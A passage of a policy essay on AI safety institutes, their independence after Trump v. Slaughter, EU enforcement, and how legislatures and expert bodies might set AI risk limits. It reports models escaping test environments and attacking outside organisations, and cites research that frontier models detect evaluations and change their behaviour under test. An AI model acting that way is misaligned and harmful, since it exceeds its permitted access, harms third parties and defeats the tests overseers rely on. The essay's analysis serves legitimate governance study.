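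The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, which matters more than its name. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. That month the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily find out what developers have agreed to or whether a model did badly in the center's tests. The fire-alarm oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described depends on people outside the agency knowing enough to raise the alarm.

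Some technical work still reaches the public. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the center. But publishing a test doesn't reveal how any particular model performed on it.

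Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

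The British institute also moved closer to the head of government that autumn, so a short reporting line doesn't by itself show that a body has lost its independence. Whether the body publishes its warnings is a better test, because politicians can quietly ignore confidential ones.

### Europe's regulator begins its first test

The EU's AI Office exercises legal powers that neither the British nor the American body has, but the AI Act gives those powers to the European Commission, and the office is one of the Commission's departments. The office's head doesn't have a Federal Reserve governor's protection from dismissal, and the commissioners can set the office's priorities.

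The office also has mixed duties. One unit works on AI safety, while others promote European AI research and the use of AI in industry. The old US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, although the office's separate safety unit offers some protection.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the EU's AI Office its first serious case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the office had asked both companies for information. It did so after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*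 (2026).

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers therefore doubt the act applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The dispute is about when a developer's safety duties begin. If they begin only when a model goes on sale, the office can't punish a company whose unreleased model attacks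 someone else's computers, even though such attacks are among the dangers a safety law most needs to cover.

If the Commission wins the legal argument, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A company with sales of $10 billion could owe $300 million, far more than New York could demand for a first violation of the RAISE Act.

Even then, the case will have moved slowly. About three months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the first reports of the Commission's requests, and a formal investigation would begin two or three months later. Both companies may have replaced the models involved before the Commission reaches a decision.

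The Commission also has reasons for delay unrelated to safety. It negotiates trade with the United States, and Rost notes that American lobbying for deregulation has already influenced how the EU implements the act. If the investigations are delayed, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the Commission needed more evidence or wanted to avoid a dispute with the US government. An independent office would have less reason to consider trade.

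The national authorities that enforce many of the act's other rules also started slowly. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had named both authorities the act requires. Spain created a central AI agency, while Finland divided the work among its existing regulators.

### Did voters ask for these changes?

The British and American governments changed their institutes after winning elections, which could mean that democracy was working. Sunak and President Biden had no right to fix their successors' priorities. If a new government had to keep its predecessor's institute unchanged, voters could replace the politicians without changing the policy. Waldron's process-related reasons also give newly elected ministers a better claim than the institute's scientists to decide which risks the public should pay to study.

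The American conversion of 2025 fits this reading fairly well. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation, so voters had some warning that Trump would want a different kind of institute. But they had no warning that in 2026 the center would stop publishing reports and the White House would withhold its testing framework, and voters can't easily endorse a policy they aren't allowed to read.

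The British case fits less well. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Kyle narrowed the institute's remit within eight months of the election, but by early 2026 the government had not passed a law requiring companies to submit their models for evaluation, according to Rost. Ministers could change the institute on their own, while the promised regulation needed a bill and time in Parliament.

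A founding statute might not have changed the result in Britain, because Labour held more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons and could have amended it. But Kyle would have had to set out how the remit was changing and defend the change in a debate. In the United States, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and would normally have needed 60 votes to rewrite the institute's mandate, so they would probably have had to win Democratic support.

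The EU also retreated from some of its AI rules when the political mood changed. But because those rules were in a statute, legislators had to vote on the changes in the Digital Omnibus, and the duties for general-purpose models survived. Statutes seem to protect a body's task better than its people. Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025 despite the law, yet companies still need the commission's licence to operate a reactor. The AI institute never had a similar power over companies.

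Two institutes are too few to prove that the lack of a statute caused the changes. Both governments also refused to sign a statement on AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, so they may have wanted to change their institutes because they had become less interested in "safety" at about the same time. The lack of a statute made it easy for them to do so.

Ministers can use the same freedom to make a body stronger. After the incidents of summer 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the government was preparing for AI agents that act beyond their instructions and cause serious harm, and that the institute was helping to write the plans. A body with a rigid statutory remit might have had to wait for Parliament to amend the law before it could help.

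### Skilled testers without the power to stop a release

Suppose government scientists find, the day before a release, that a new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The British institute could warn the developer, ministers and the public, but it couldn't delay the release. The American center could warn the developer and the White House. The AI Office could demand documents and evaluate the model itself, and the Commission could later restrict the model or fine the company. None of the three has the FDA's power to refuse approval.

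Araujo and colleagues argue that the first institutes benefited from having no regulatory powers, because they could stay small and avoid much of the political conflict that comes with regulating an important industry. They also attracted leading researchers. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models with human feedback, and the British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, a prominent safety researcher.

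This is a good argument for starting with a technical institute, but later events have weakened it. Lacking the power to block a model didn't protect the American center, which lost two directors in a few months. It also left both institutes dependent on companies' goodwill. Araujo and colleagues suggest that developers cooperate partly because they expect tougher rules if they refuse. That works only if developers believe the threat, and they have less reason to believe it after President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" in September 2026.

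Britain has a further problem because most of the leading developers are American. Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The companies or the US government could end that access, however good Britain's testers are. Rost adds that if a developer refuses to provide a model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

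Rost rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The ratings below cover accountability, the power to correct or halt an AI system, and resilience, meaning how well the arrangement would cope if part of it failed.

| Arrangement | Accountability | Power to correct or halt AI | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for medical devices that use AI | Strong | Strong | Strained |
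| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| UK institute | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The British institute does better than the EU on accountability because it publishes much of its work, but it fails on the power to act. These are the judgements of one researcher, Rost, and one looks wrong. He rates voluntary commitments above the British institute on the power to correct AI because developers can change their own models. But his stated question is whether anyone outside the company can change them, and by that standard both the commitments and the institute should fail. He acknowledges that a reviewer could reasonably rate the commitments lower.

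The institutes' skill also has limits. Their tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it has none. Rost cites research in which frontier models could detect with up to 80% accuracy whether someone was evaluating them, and he notes that such models can adjust their behaviour during a test. Nuclear inspectors don't face this difficulty, because the centrifuges they count and the traces of uranium they measure don't change in response to an inspection.

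A law that made British testing compulsory would therefore solve the problem of access, but it would not make the results reliable. Narayan said the government would explore whether British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify developers' claims about how they build and run their models. If that worked, an inspector could check some facts about a model without trusting the company or the model's behaviour under test.

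## Can a government still make an AI safety body independent?

If Congress set an AI safety body's task by statute, a president couldn't change that task alone. But in most cases the statute could no longer protect the body's leaders from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 29, 2026), the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, for any reason or none.

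### How the president won the power to dismiss commissioners

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has five seats with staggered seven-year terms. No more than three members may belong to one party, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter, whom Trump had first nominated in 2018, sued to get her job back.

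She had a precedent about the same agency and the same clause. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed his policies. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court sided with the executor. The justices reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members used none of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

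The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. No one person can carry out every law, so the president needs officers. Roberts argued that those officers use the president's power rather than their own. If the president couldn't dismiss them, he said, they could use that power against the president's wishes, and voters wouldn't know whom to blame. He quoted James Madison's "chain of dependence", in which the lowest officials depend on the president and the president depends on the public. He also relied on the first Congress, which in his reading accepted in 1789 that presidents could remove their department heads at will.

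Tucker also worries about officials whom voters can't remove, but he wants the legislature to set them clear goals and supervise them. Roberts makes them all the president's subordinates. He adds that agencies insulated from the president don't escape politics, because they tend to become more obedient to Congress. People who think a legislature should hold AI safety principles may see that obedience as an advantage.

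Presidential control also gives voters less power over AI safety than the argument suggests. They judge a president, like a legislator, on the economy, wars and everything else at once. A president in a second term can't run again, so voters who objected to the release of a dangerous model could punish only the president's party.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, accepted that accountability matters but argued that stability and impartial administration are constitutional values too. In her view, Congress and the president may decide by statute how to balance these values. She pointed out that presidents had plenty of influence over the FTC even when they couldn't fire its members for disagreeing with them. Presidents chose the chair and shaped the budget, and the agency's priorities shifted from one administration to the next.

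Sotomayor also explained that the ruling weakens the other protections for an agency's independence, because a president can defeat a party balance rule by firing every member from the other party and can cut any fixed term short. By the time she wrote, the FTC had only two members left.

### What counts as executive power?

Roberts classed three kinds of FTC work as executive: making rules with the force of law, investigating companies and judging cases against them in-house, and suing them for penalties. An AI safety body that set binding tests, refused releases or fined developers would almost certainly exercise executive power too.

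The Court did not say where executive power ends. Roberts left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. He also suggested that a body that only gathers information for Congress might fall outside the rule. Sotomayor warned that the majority's reasoning could eventually reach junior officials and career civil servants, whose protection the majority didn't discuss. This matters for an AI safety body because an evaluator who runs the tests may need protection more than the commissioner who announces the result.

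Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the power its decision gave the president. Congress had granted broad powers to agencies it believed were independent, and the president now controls those powers. To take them back, Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The same would be true of an AI commission created today. If Congress gave it power to block models, every later president would have that power, including one who wanted to delay the model of a company that had supported an opponent. Gorsuch described a similar danger, that any business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face another agency's rule.

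### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court stopped the president from immediately removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor.

| | *Slaughter* | *Cook* |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Federal Trade Commission | Federal Reserve |
| Reason the president gave | Conflict with his administration's priorities | Alleged mortgage fraud |
| Vote | 6 to 3 for the president | 5 to 4 against him |
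| For-cause protection | Unconstitutional | Constitutional |
| Official's position | Loses her job | Stays while her case continues |

No president had tried to fire a Fed governor in the bank's 111-year history. Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, held that the law entitled Cook to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that a social media post demanding her resignation was not enough. He also wrote that "cause" must mean something substantial, because otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would vote knowing that.

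He justified the Fed's special treatment by its history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, influenced the money supply, but the president did not fully control them. Brookings notes that presidents could appoint only a fifth of their directors.

Roberts's history includes a version of the commitment argument. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Roberts wrote that Congress then realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by giving someone else the power to create money. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, wanted private directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

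Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* argues that this history doesn't support the exception. The First Bank was a private company with shareholders, so its independence doesn't show that the founders let Congress protect government officials from the president. Hamilton also wanted the treasury secretary, whom the president could dismiss, to be able to inspect the bank. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it.

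Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh fully supported both opinions. As Just Security points out, new justices could therefore narrow the Fed's exception or extend it to other agencies.

### Could an AI body use the same exception?

Roberts exempted the Fed because of its lineage, and he rejected Slaughter's proposal that Congress may protect officials from removal whenever it has reasonable grounds. A supporter could argue that an AI safety body has the same purpose as the Fed, since both would make a promise believable by giving a tempting power to someone who can refuse to use it for short-term gain. But a shared purpose would not give the body the Fed's lineage. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Fed the only exception so far and suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when it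 considers other officials.

AI safety has no close precedent from the founding era. The nearest early one is probably steamboat inspection. After a series of deadly boiler explosions, Congress passed a law in 1838 that had federal judges appoint the inspectors. But that was half a century after the founding, and in 1852 Congress had the president appoint the senior inspectors. The 1838 law would be a weak basis for an independent commission with power over the whole AI industry.

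Congress might try to give the job to the Fed. But Roberts declined in a footnote to suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon has nothing to do with monetary policy.

A specialised court is more promising. Congress could let the president control the AI regulator but have judges with protected terms hear appeals against its decisions. If the Supreme Court accepted this, a developer would have some protection against a politically motivated refusal. But a developer wouldn't appeal a politically motivated approval, so to protect the public as well, the law would have to let someone else, such as a state or an independent tester, bring the case.

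### What happened to the proposals for an AI commission?

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed an independent AI agency in June 2026, shortly before the ruling. Khanna (2026), in *AI for the People*, had already described the president as "dramatically unwilling" to make sure that AI's benefits reach everyone, so it made sense for him to want an agency that the president couldn't control. After the ruling, the president could almost certainly control any federal agency with power over developers.

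Sunstein made his proposal in September, knowing about the ruling. He still thinks there is a good argument for independence, because it would reduce political pressure, but he thinks Congress probably lacks the power to provide it. He would create the commission anyway. It could investigate companies, make rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats.

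A commission under the president is still an improvement if the main problem is that nobody in government can stop a dangerous release, since at least one elected official could act. But it could make matters worse if the main problem is that politicians will favour some developers or let products through because they are popular. Sunstein's requirement for judicial review would help with favouritism, but a court would usually hear only the cases that someone had a reason to bring.

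Some legislators weren't relying on independence even before the ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the Obernolte and Trahan draft would put oversight in the Commerce Department's AI center. Every six months, large developers would have to hire licensed private auditors and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The auditors would have some distance from politics because they wouldn't work for the president. But the developers would pay them, so the draft would somewhat reduce the risk of political pressure while increasing the risk of capture by the companies they audit.

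The FTC is an early example of a commission making AI policy without removal protection. Days after the ruling, it published a policy statement on AI. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) notes that the statement closely tracked the Trump administration's AI agenda, including its order against "woke AI". The FTC also asserted that its founding act could override certain state AI laws, although it acknowledged that the act has no express provision for this.

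This is weak evidence about what the ruling changed. Trump had fired both Democrats more than a year earlier and had chosen the chair, so the FTC might well have published the same statement if Slaughter had won. The ruling matters more for the next commissioner who disagrees with such a statement, because the president can now lawfully dismiss that commissioner.

### How courts push detail back to Congress

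A court doesn't have to accept the FTC's claim about state laws. Federal judges used to generally accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. This limits what an agency can do, whether it is following the president's orders or resisting them.

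It would also make a short safety principle less useful. Suppose a law forbids the "release" of a model without adequate safeguards, and the safety body decides that letting a developer's own staff use a model counts as a release. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted that reading if it was reasonable. Now the court would choose the best reading itself, and might conclude that "release" means offering a model to customers. In that case, the law wouldn't cover even the most dangerous models while developers used them only internally.

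Congress can avoid some of these disputes by stating explicitly that the body may define a term. Judges must then respect the body's definition if it falls within the limits Congress set, although they decide where those limits are. *Loper Bright* also did not change the more lenient review that courts give to an agency's factual findings. An evaluator's conclusion that a model failed a test would therefore be harder to overturn in court than a commission's conclusion about what the statute covers.

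An agency needs even clearer permission to make large decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court considered a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency to cut emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The agency relied on an old provision about the best system for reducing emissions. The Court ruled that a decision of such economic and political importance required clear authorisation from Congress, which the provision did not give. By the same reasoning, an AI body with a general duty to protect the public probably couldn't halt the training of all models above a certain size unless its statute clearly gave it that power.

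An AI body might also have to sue in an ordinary court to fine a developer. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people are entitled to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties against them for fraud. If the same rule applied to an AI body, jurors with no technical training could decide whether a company had misled the regulator about a model.

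Gorsuch wants to go further and enforce the old principle that Congress may not delegate legislative power. He would let Congress leave details to others, but only after making the law itself. Under a strict version, "no release without adequate safeguards" could be too vague to be a valid law. The Court hasn't gone that far, and in 2025 it upheld a broad delegation to the communications regulator.

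Together, these decisions strengthen the legal case for Congress to hold AI safety principles, but they don't make Congress better at doing so. It would have to anticipate more of the technology's development when it writes the statute and revisit the statute more often as the technology changes. Congress hasn't yet passed a general safety law for frontier models.

### Europe limits discretion, and Britain limits very little

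The European Union has a different rule about which decisions its agencies may make, which comes from a 1958 court case. The authority that ran Europe's coal and steel community had let two private bodies manage a scheme to even out scrap metal prices. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the charges it had to pay. The European Court of Justice ruled that the authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, which courts could check against objective criteria, but not broad discretion to make policy.

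The court later applied the Meroni doctrine to EU agencies, though less strictly than some people expected. Britain challenged a law that let the EU's financial markets agency restrict short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. In 2014 the court upheld the power because the law set out detailed conditions for using it and judges could review the agency's decisions.

An independent EU agency could therefore probably block an AI model that had failed tests described in legislation, but it probably couldn't decide how much catastrophic risk Europeans should accept. This is close to Debelle and Fischer's distinction between the freedom to choose goals and the freedom to choose how to reach them. The AI Office avoids this limit because it is part of the Commission, which has much wider powers, but being part of the Commission also means it isn't independent. Giving an AI body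 the broad discretion and protection of the European Central Bank would require a treaty change, which every member state would have to ratify.

In 2010 the European Court of Justice also rejected an argument much like Roberts's. EU law requires national data protection regulators to have "complete independence", but German states supervised some of theirs. Germany argued that democracy required this, because officials must answer to a government that answers to parliament. On the court's reasoning, democratic control doesn't depend on the power to dismiss, because a parliament can still define a regulator's powers, help to appoint its leaders and require it to report, and courts can review the regulator's decisions.

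Britain has no comparable constitutional obstacle. Parliament could pass a law that gave the AI Security Institute a fixed task, protected its directors and let it block models. It did something similar for the Bank of England in 1998, when it gave the bank control over interest rates. Ministers kept the power to choose the inflation target, and the Treasury may give the bank orders in extreme economic circumstances. These orders lapse after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve them.

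But one Parliament can't bind the next. In 2011 legislators limited the prime minister's power to call early elections, and in 2022 a new majority repealed the law. A government with a comfortable majority could abolish an AI regulator's protection in the same way.

In January 2025, British ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth pushed out the chair of the competition authority. They temporarily replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business. The independence of British regulators therefore depends heavily on whether ministers think they will suffer for interfering.

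### What can still protect an AI body in the United States?

Congress could put an AI safety body in the legislative branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is one such agency. Its head serves a fifteen-year term and can be removed only by Congress. A similar AI body could test models, investigate accidents and publish its findings even if the president objected.

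A safety body in the legislative branch couldn't license models or punish developers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the head of the GAO couldn't decide on binding budget cuts, because an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. The body would also need access to the models. In June 2026 Trump asked developers to voluntarily let the executive branch review their models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Congress would have to obtain its own access through voluntary agreements, subpoenas or a new law.

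Even a body in the legislative branch may not be fully secure. In May 2025 the Trump administration tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress, shortly after her office released a report on AI training. Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)* records that the Supreme Court put off the government's request to remove her during the lawsuit until it had decided *Slaughter* and *Cook*. The Court then refused the request, but the Congressional Research Service stresses that this did not settle who was right. A body that only tested models and reported to Congress would have a stronger claim to protection than the Copyright Office, because the Office also issues regulations.

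States can create independent bodies with real power over developers, because the constitutional rule in *Slaughter* applies only to federal officials. California's constitution protects the commissioners who regulate its electricity companies. The governor appoints them for six-year terms, but only the legislature can remove them, and removal requires a two-thirds vote and a serious fault such as corruption. California could protect an AI commission in a similar way. New York chose not to give its new AI office this kind of protection and put it in a department whose head the governor appoints.

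A state body would be independent of the president, but Congress could preempt its rules, as the Obernolte and Trahan draft would. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which argues for the draft, says state attorneys general could opt in to enforce the national standard. They would then enforce rules they couldn't make stricter. A state would also struggle to judge some of the worst risks, since federal agencies hold most of the secret intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers.

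Protected funding would stop legislators from cutting off an AI body's money, but not a president who controlled its leaders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress for it every year, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. Congress could fund an AI body in a similar way, or through the industry fees that Sunstein suggests. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Fed that the bureau didn't need any more money for the next quarter.

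Appointment rules could be more effective, because the Constitution gives the Senate its role in confirming senior officials. If the law required at least four of five commissioners to approve any frontier model before its release, and a president fired two opponents, the remaining three couldn't approve anything until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

The same rule would backfire if developers could release models unless the commission stopped them. A president could then end enforcement by firing commissioners and not nominating replacements. The National Labor Relations Board was similarly unable to decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump's dismissal of one member had left it with too few members.

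A law could also require the body to publish its evaluators' findings, and require any official who overrules the evaluators to explain why. Courts could enforce both requirements. They can also still strike down an arbitrary decision, as a judge did when the health secretary overruled the FDA on emergency contraception. Under such a law, the Commerce Department's AI center couldn't have quietly stopped publishing its safety reports.

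A judge can order officials to publish a report but can't ensure that it is honest. A president who can't suppress one finding may still be able to replace the people who would write the next. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule had moved tens of thousands of federal jobs into a category with weaker protection against dismissal. A misleading report would be easier to detect if outside scientists could study the same models, but developers would have to give them access, either voluntarily or because the law required it.

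Sunstein proposes instead that the president publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause. He admits that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still be important. Informal protection of this kind has worked before. The Securities and Exchange Commission's statute did not explicitly protect its members from dismissal, yet presidents treated them as protected for decades. If a president broke the promise by removing an AI commissioner, the dismissal would draw attention to whatever the commissioner had refused to approve.

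A promise would be somewhat stronger if the government wrote it into a regulation. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that a regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor bound the executive branch while it remained in force. The government would at least have to repeal the regulation openly before dismissing anyone, although after *Slaughter* a court might refuse to enforce it against the president. The next president could still withdraw the promise, whether it was made in a speech or a regulation, so a developer planning a model that takes several years to build would have little reason to rely on it.

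## How can the work be divided between a legislature and a safety body?

If the law can't fully protect a safety body's leaders, it matters more which decisions they get to make. Britain has twice divided contested decisions between Parliament and experts, first in embryo research and then in climate policy. Both arrangements have lasted long enough to show what happens when the science or the government changes.

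### Embryo research: a limit that anyone can count

In 1982, four years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England, the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow scientists to do with human embryos. Its sixteen members never agreed on when an embryo gains moral status, and three opposed all embryo research. In 1984 the majority recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a faint line called the primitive streak forms, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins.

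Parliament took six years to act on the report. In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill to end embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, and scientists campaigned for the research. In 1990 the government gave MPs a free vote between a ban and the 14-day limit, and they chose the limit by 364 to 193.

The resulting act makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to keep or use an embryo beyond the 14-day limit. Research before then still needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which must be satisfied that the project serves a purpose listed in the law and requires human embryos. The HFEA can therefore refuse research that stays within the limit, such as a project that stops at day 5, but it can't approve research that goes past it.

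Parliament also decided the later questions of principle. In December 2000 MPs voted 366 to 174 to let the HFEA license embryo research on serious diseases, which opened the way to stem cell work. In 2015 they voted 382 to 128 to allow a treatment that uses a donor's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, to replace faulty ones. An expert panel convened by the HFEA had reviewed the science three times before that vote. The HFEA licensed the first clinic in 2017, and it considers each patient's case separately.

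A cloning technique that legislators hadn't foreseen tested the arrangement. The 1990 act described an embryo as the product of fertilisation, but the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could make an embryo without it. A campaign group sued, and on November 15, 2001 a judge ruled that the act didn't cover cloned embryos. Nothing then clearly stopped anyone from trying to clone a baby in Britain. Parliament banned that within three weeks, and higher courts later decided that the original act had covered cloned embryos after all. Hardly anyone in Parliament wanted to defend cloning babies, so the speed of the ban is weak evidence of how fast legislators would close a gap that a powerful industry wanted to keep open.

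The 14-day limit has lasted for more than 35 years, but this is weaker evidence for leaving principles to legislators than it seems, because for most of that time the limit did not restrict researchers. Until 2016, nobody had kept a human embryo alive in a laboratory for anywhere near 14 days. Pressure to extend the limit has grown since, and the HFEA itself has backed a limit of 28 days. An AI limit strict enough to matter would cost some companies billions of dollars from the start.

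Nobody can measure moral status, so the Warnock committee set a 14-day limit on embryo research instead. A one-in-10,000 limit on the risk of mass deaths has the same problem, because no test can yet show whether a model meets it. Legislators could instead choose a marker that evaluators can observe. For example, the law might forbid the release of any model that raises the share of untrained volunteers who can complete a set of laboratory tasks from 5% to 20%. Those figures would be somewhat arbitrary, as 14 days is, and the marker would miss other dangers. But legislators could debate the marker, and a safety body could check it without deciding how much risk society should accept.

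### Climate policy: ministers have to answer the experts

The Climate Change Act 2008 committed Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. It also requires a "carbon budget", a cap on total emissions, for every five-year period. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends each cap, ministers propose one, and both houses of Parliament vote on it. Ministers may depart from the recommendation but must publish their reasons. They must set each budget about twelve years before it begins, so later governments will have to meet most of the budgets they set.

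The committee can't give orders, yet ministers adopted the level it recommended for each of the first six budgets. In 2019 it advised a stricter target of net zero emissions by 2050, which the House of Commons approved after about ninety minutes of debate, without a formal vote. That was very little scrutiny for such an expensive commitment, and it suggests a legislature can have the final say and still leave most of the thinking to its advisers.

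Britain met its first three carbon budgets, and its emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level. The 2008 recession and the decline of coal helped, so these results aren't all due to the act. But the act did give citizens something to enforce in court. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the budgets were unlawful.

Politicians can keep a target and still weaken the policies meant to reach it. In 2023 Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035 without changing any carbon budget. Politicians can also try to remove the target. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won power, although nearly all Conservative MPs had supported it in 2008. But Parliament would have to pass the repeal, and opponents could use the Climate Change Committee's published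 advice to argue against it.

This arrangement suits choosing the limit, which is the slow part of AI safety. A committee could recommend each year which abilities should require permission before release, and ministers could accept the advice or explain why not. It suits individual releases much less well, because a decision about a finished AI model may be needed within days. AI safety also lacks an annual measure of success like climate policy's emissions figures.

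### What would the US proposals do?

American proposals divide the work quite differently. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days and fine those who don't comply at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to hand over code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data on request, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

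In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a House draft called the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a research institute, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model moved Trahan to join. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office, the draft would have established the Commerce Department's AI center in law, with a director chosen by the commerce secretary, but it asked the center for voluntary standards. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill with stronger powers, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

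The campaign group ControlAI wants a much more powerful regulator. The group's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a commission outside the Commerce Department, with staggered terms, a balance between the parties and funding from industry fees.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | ControlAI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk threshold? | Nobody yet; the Energy Department would make recommendations to Congress | Congress, in words; private verifiers judge whether developers meet it | An expert board inside the regulator |
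| Who tests? | Energy Department | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | The regulator, through licensing |
| Who can stop a release? | Developers may not deploy without taking part, but there is no pass mark | The commerce secretary, for a limited time | The regulator can refuse a licence, and the board can order a shutdown |
| Who can dismiss the decision-maker? | The president | The president | The president, after *Slaughter*, despite fixed terms |
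| What happens to state law? | Stays in force | Congress preempts rules on three subjects | The plan doesn't say |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would mainly help Congress learn. The Energy Department would send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight every year, giving legislators test results to debate before they chose a threshold. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money and gives the department no authority to regulate. But the *Review* also calls the reporting duties a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. If that happened, officials would set a standard that Congress had never debated.

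### A principle with no number

The FRONTIER Act defines its safety principle more fully than most. Developers should reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, weighing the likelihood and size of both. This answers the complaint that safety officials ignore benefits, but it can permit risks that a fixed limit would prohibit.

Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people, which is an average of 1,000 deaths. If its medical uses are likely to save 2,000 lives, the model passes the bill's test, even though its risk is ten times what a one-in-10,000 limit would allow. Someone who cares only about the average number of deaths should approve the release, but someone who thinks a single disaster on that scale is worse than the same number of scattered deaths should not.

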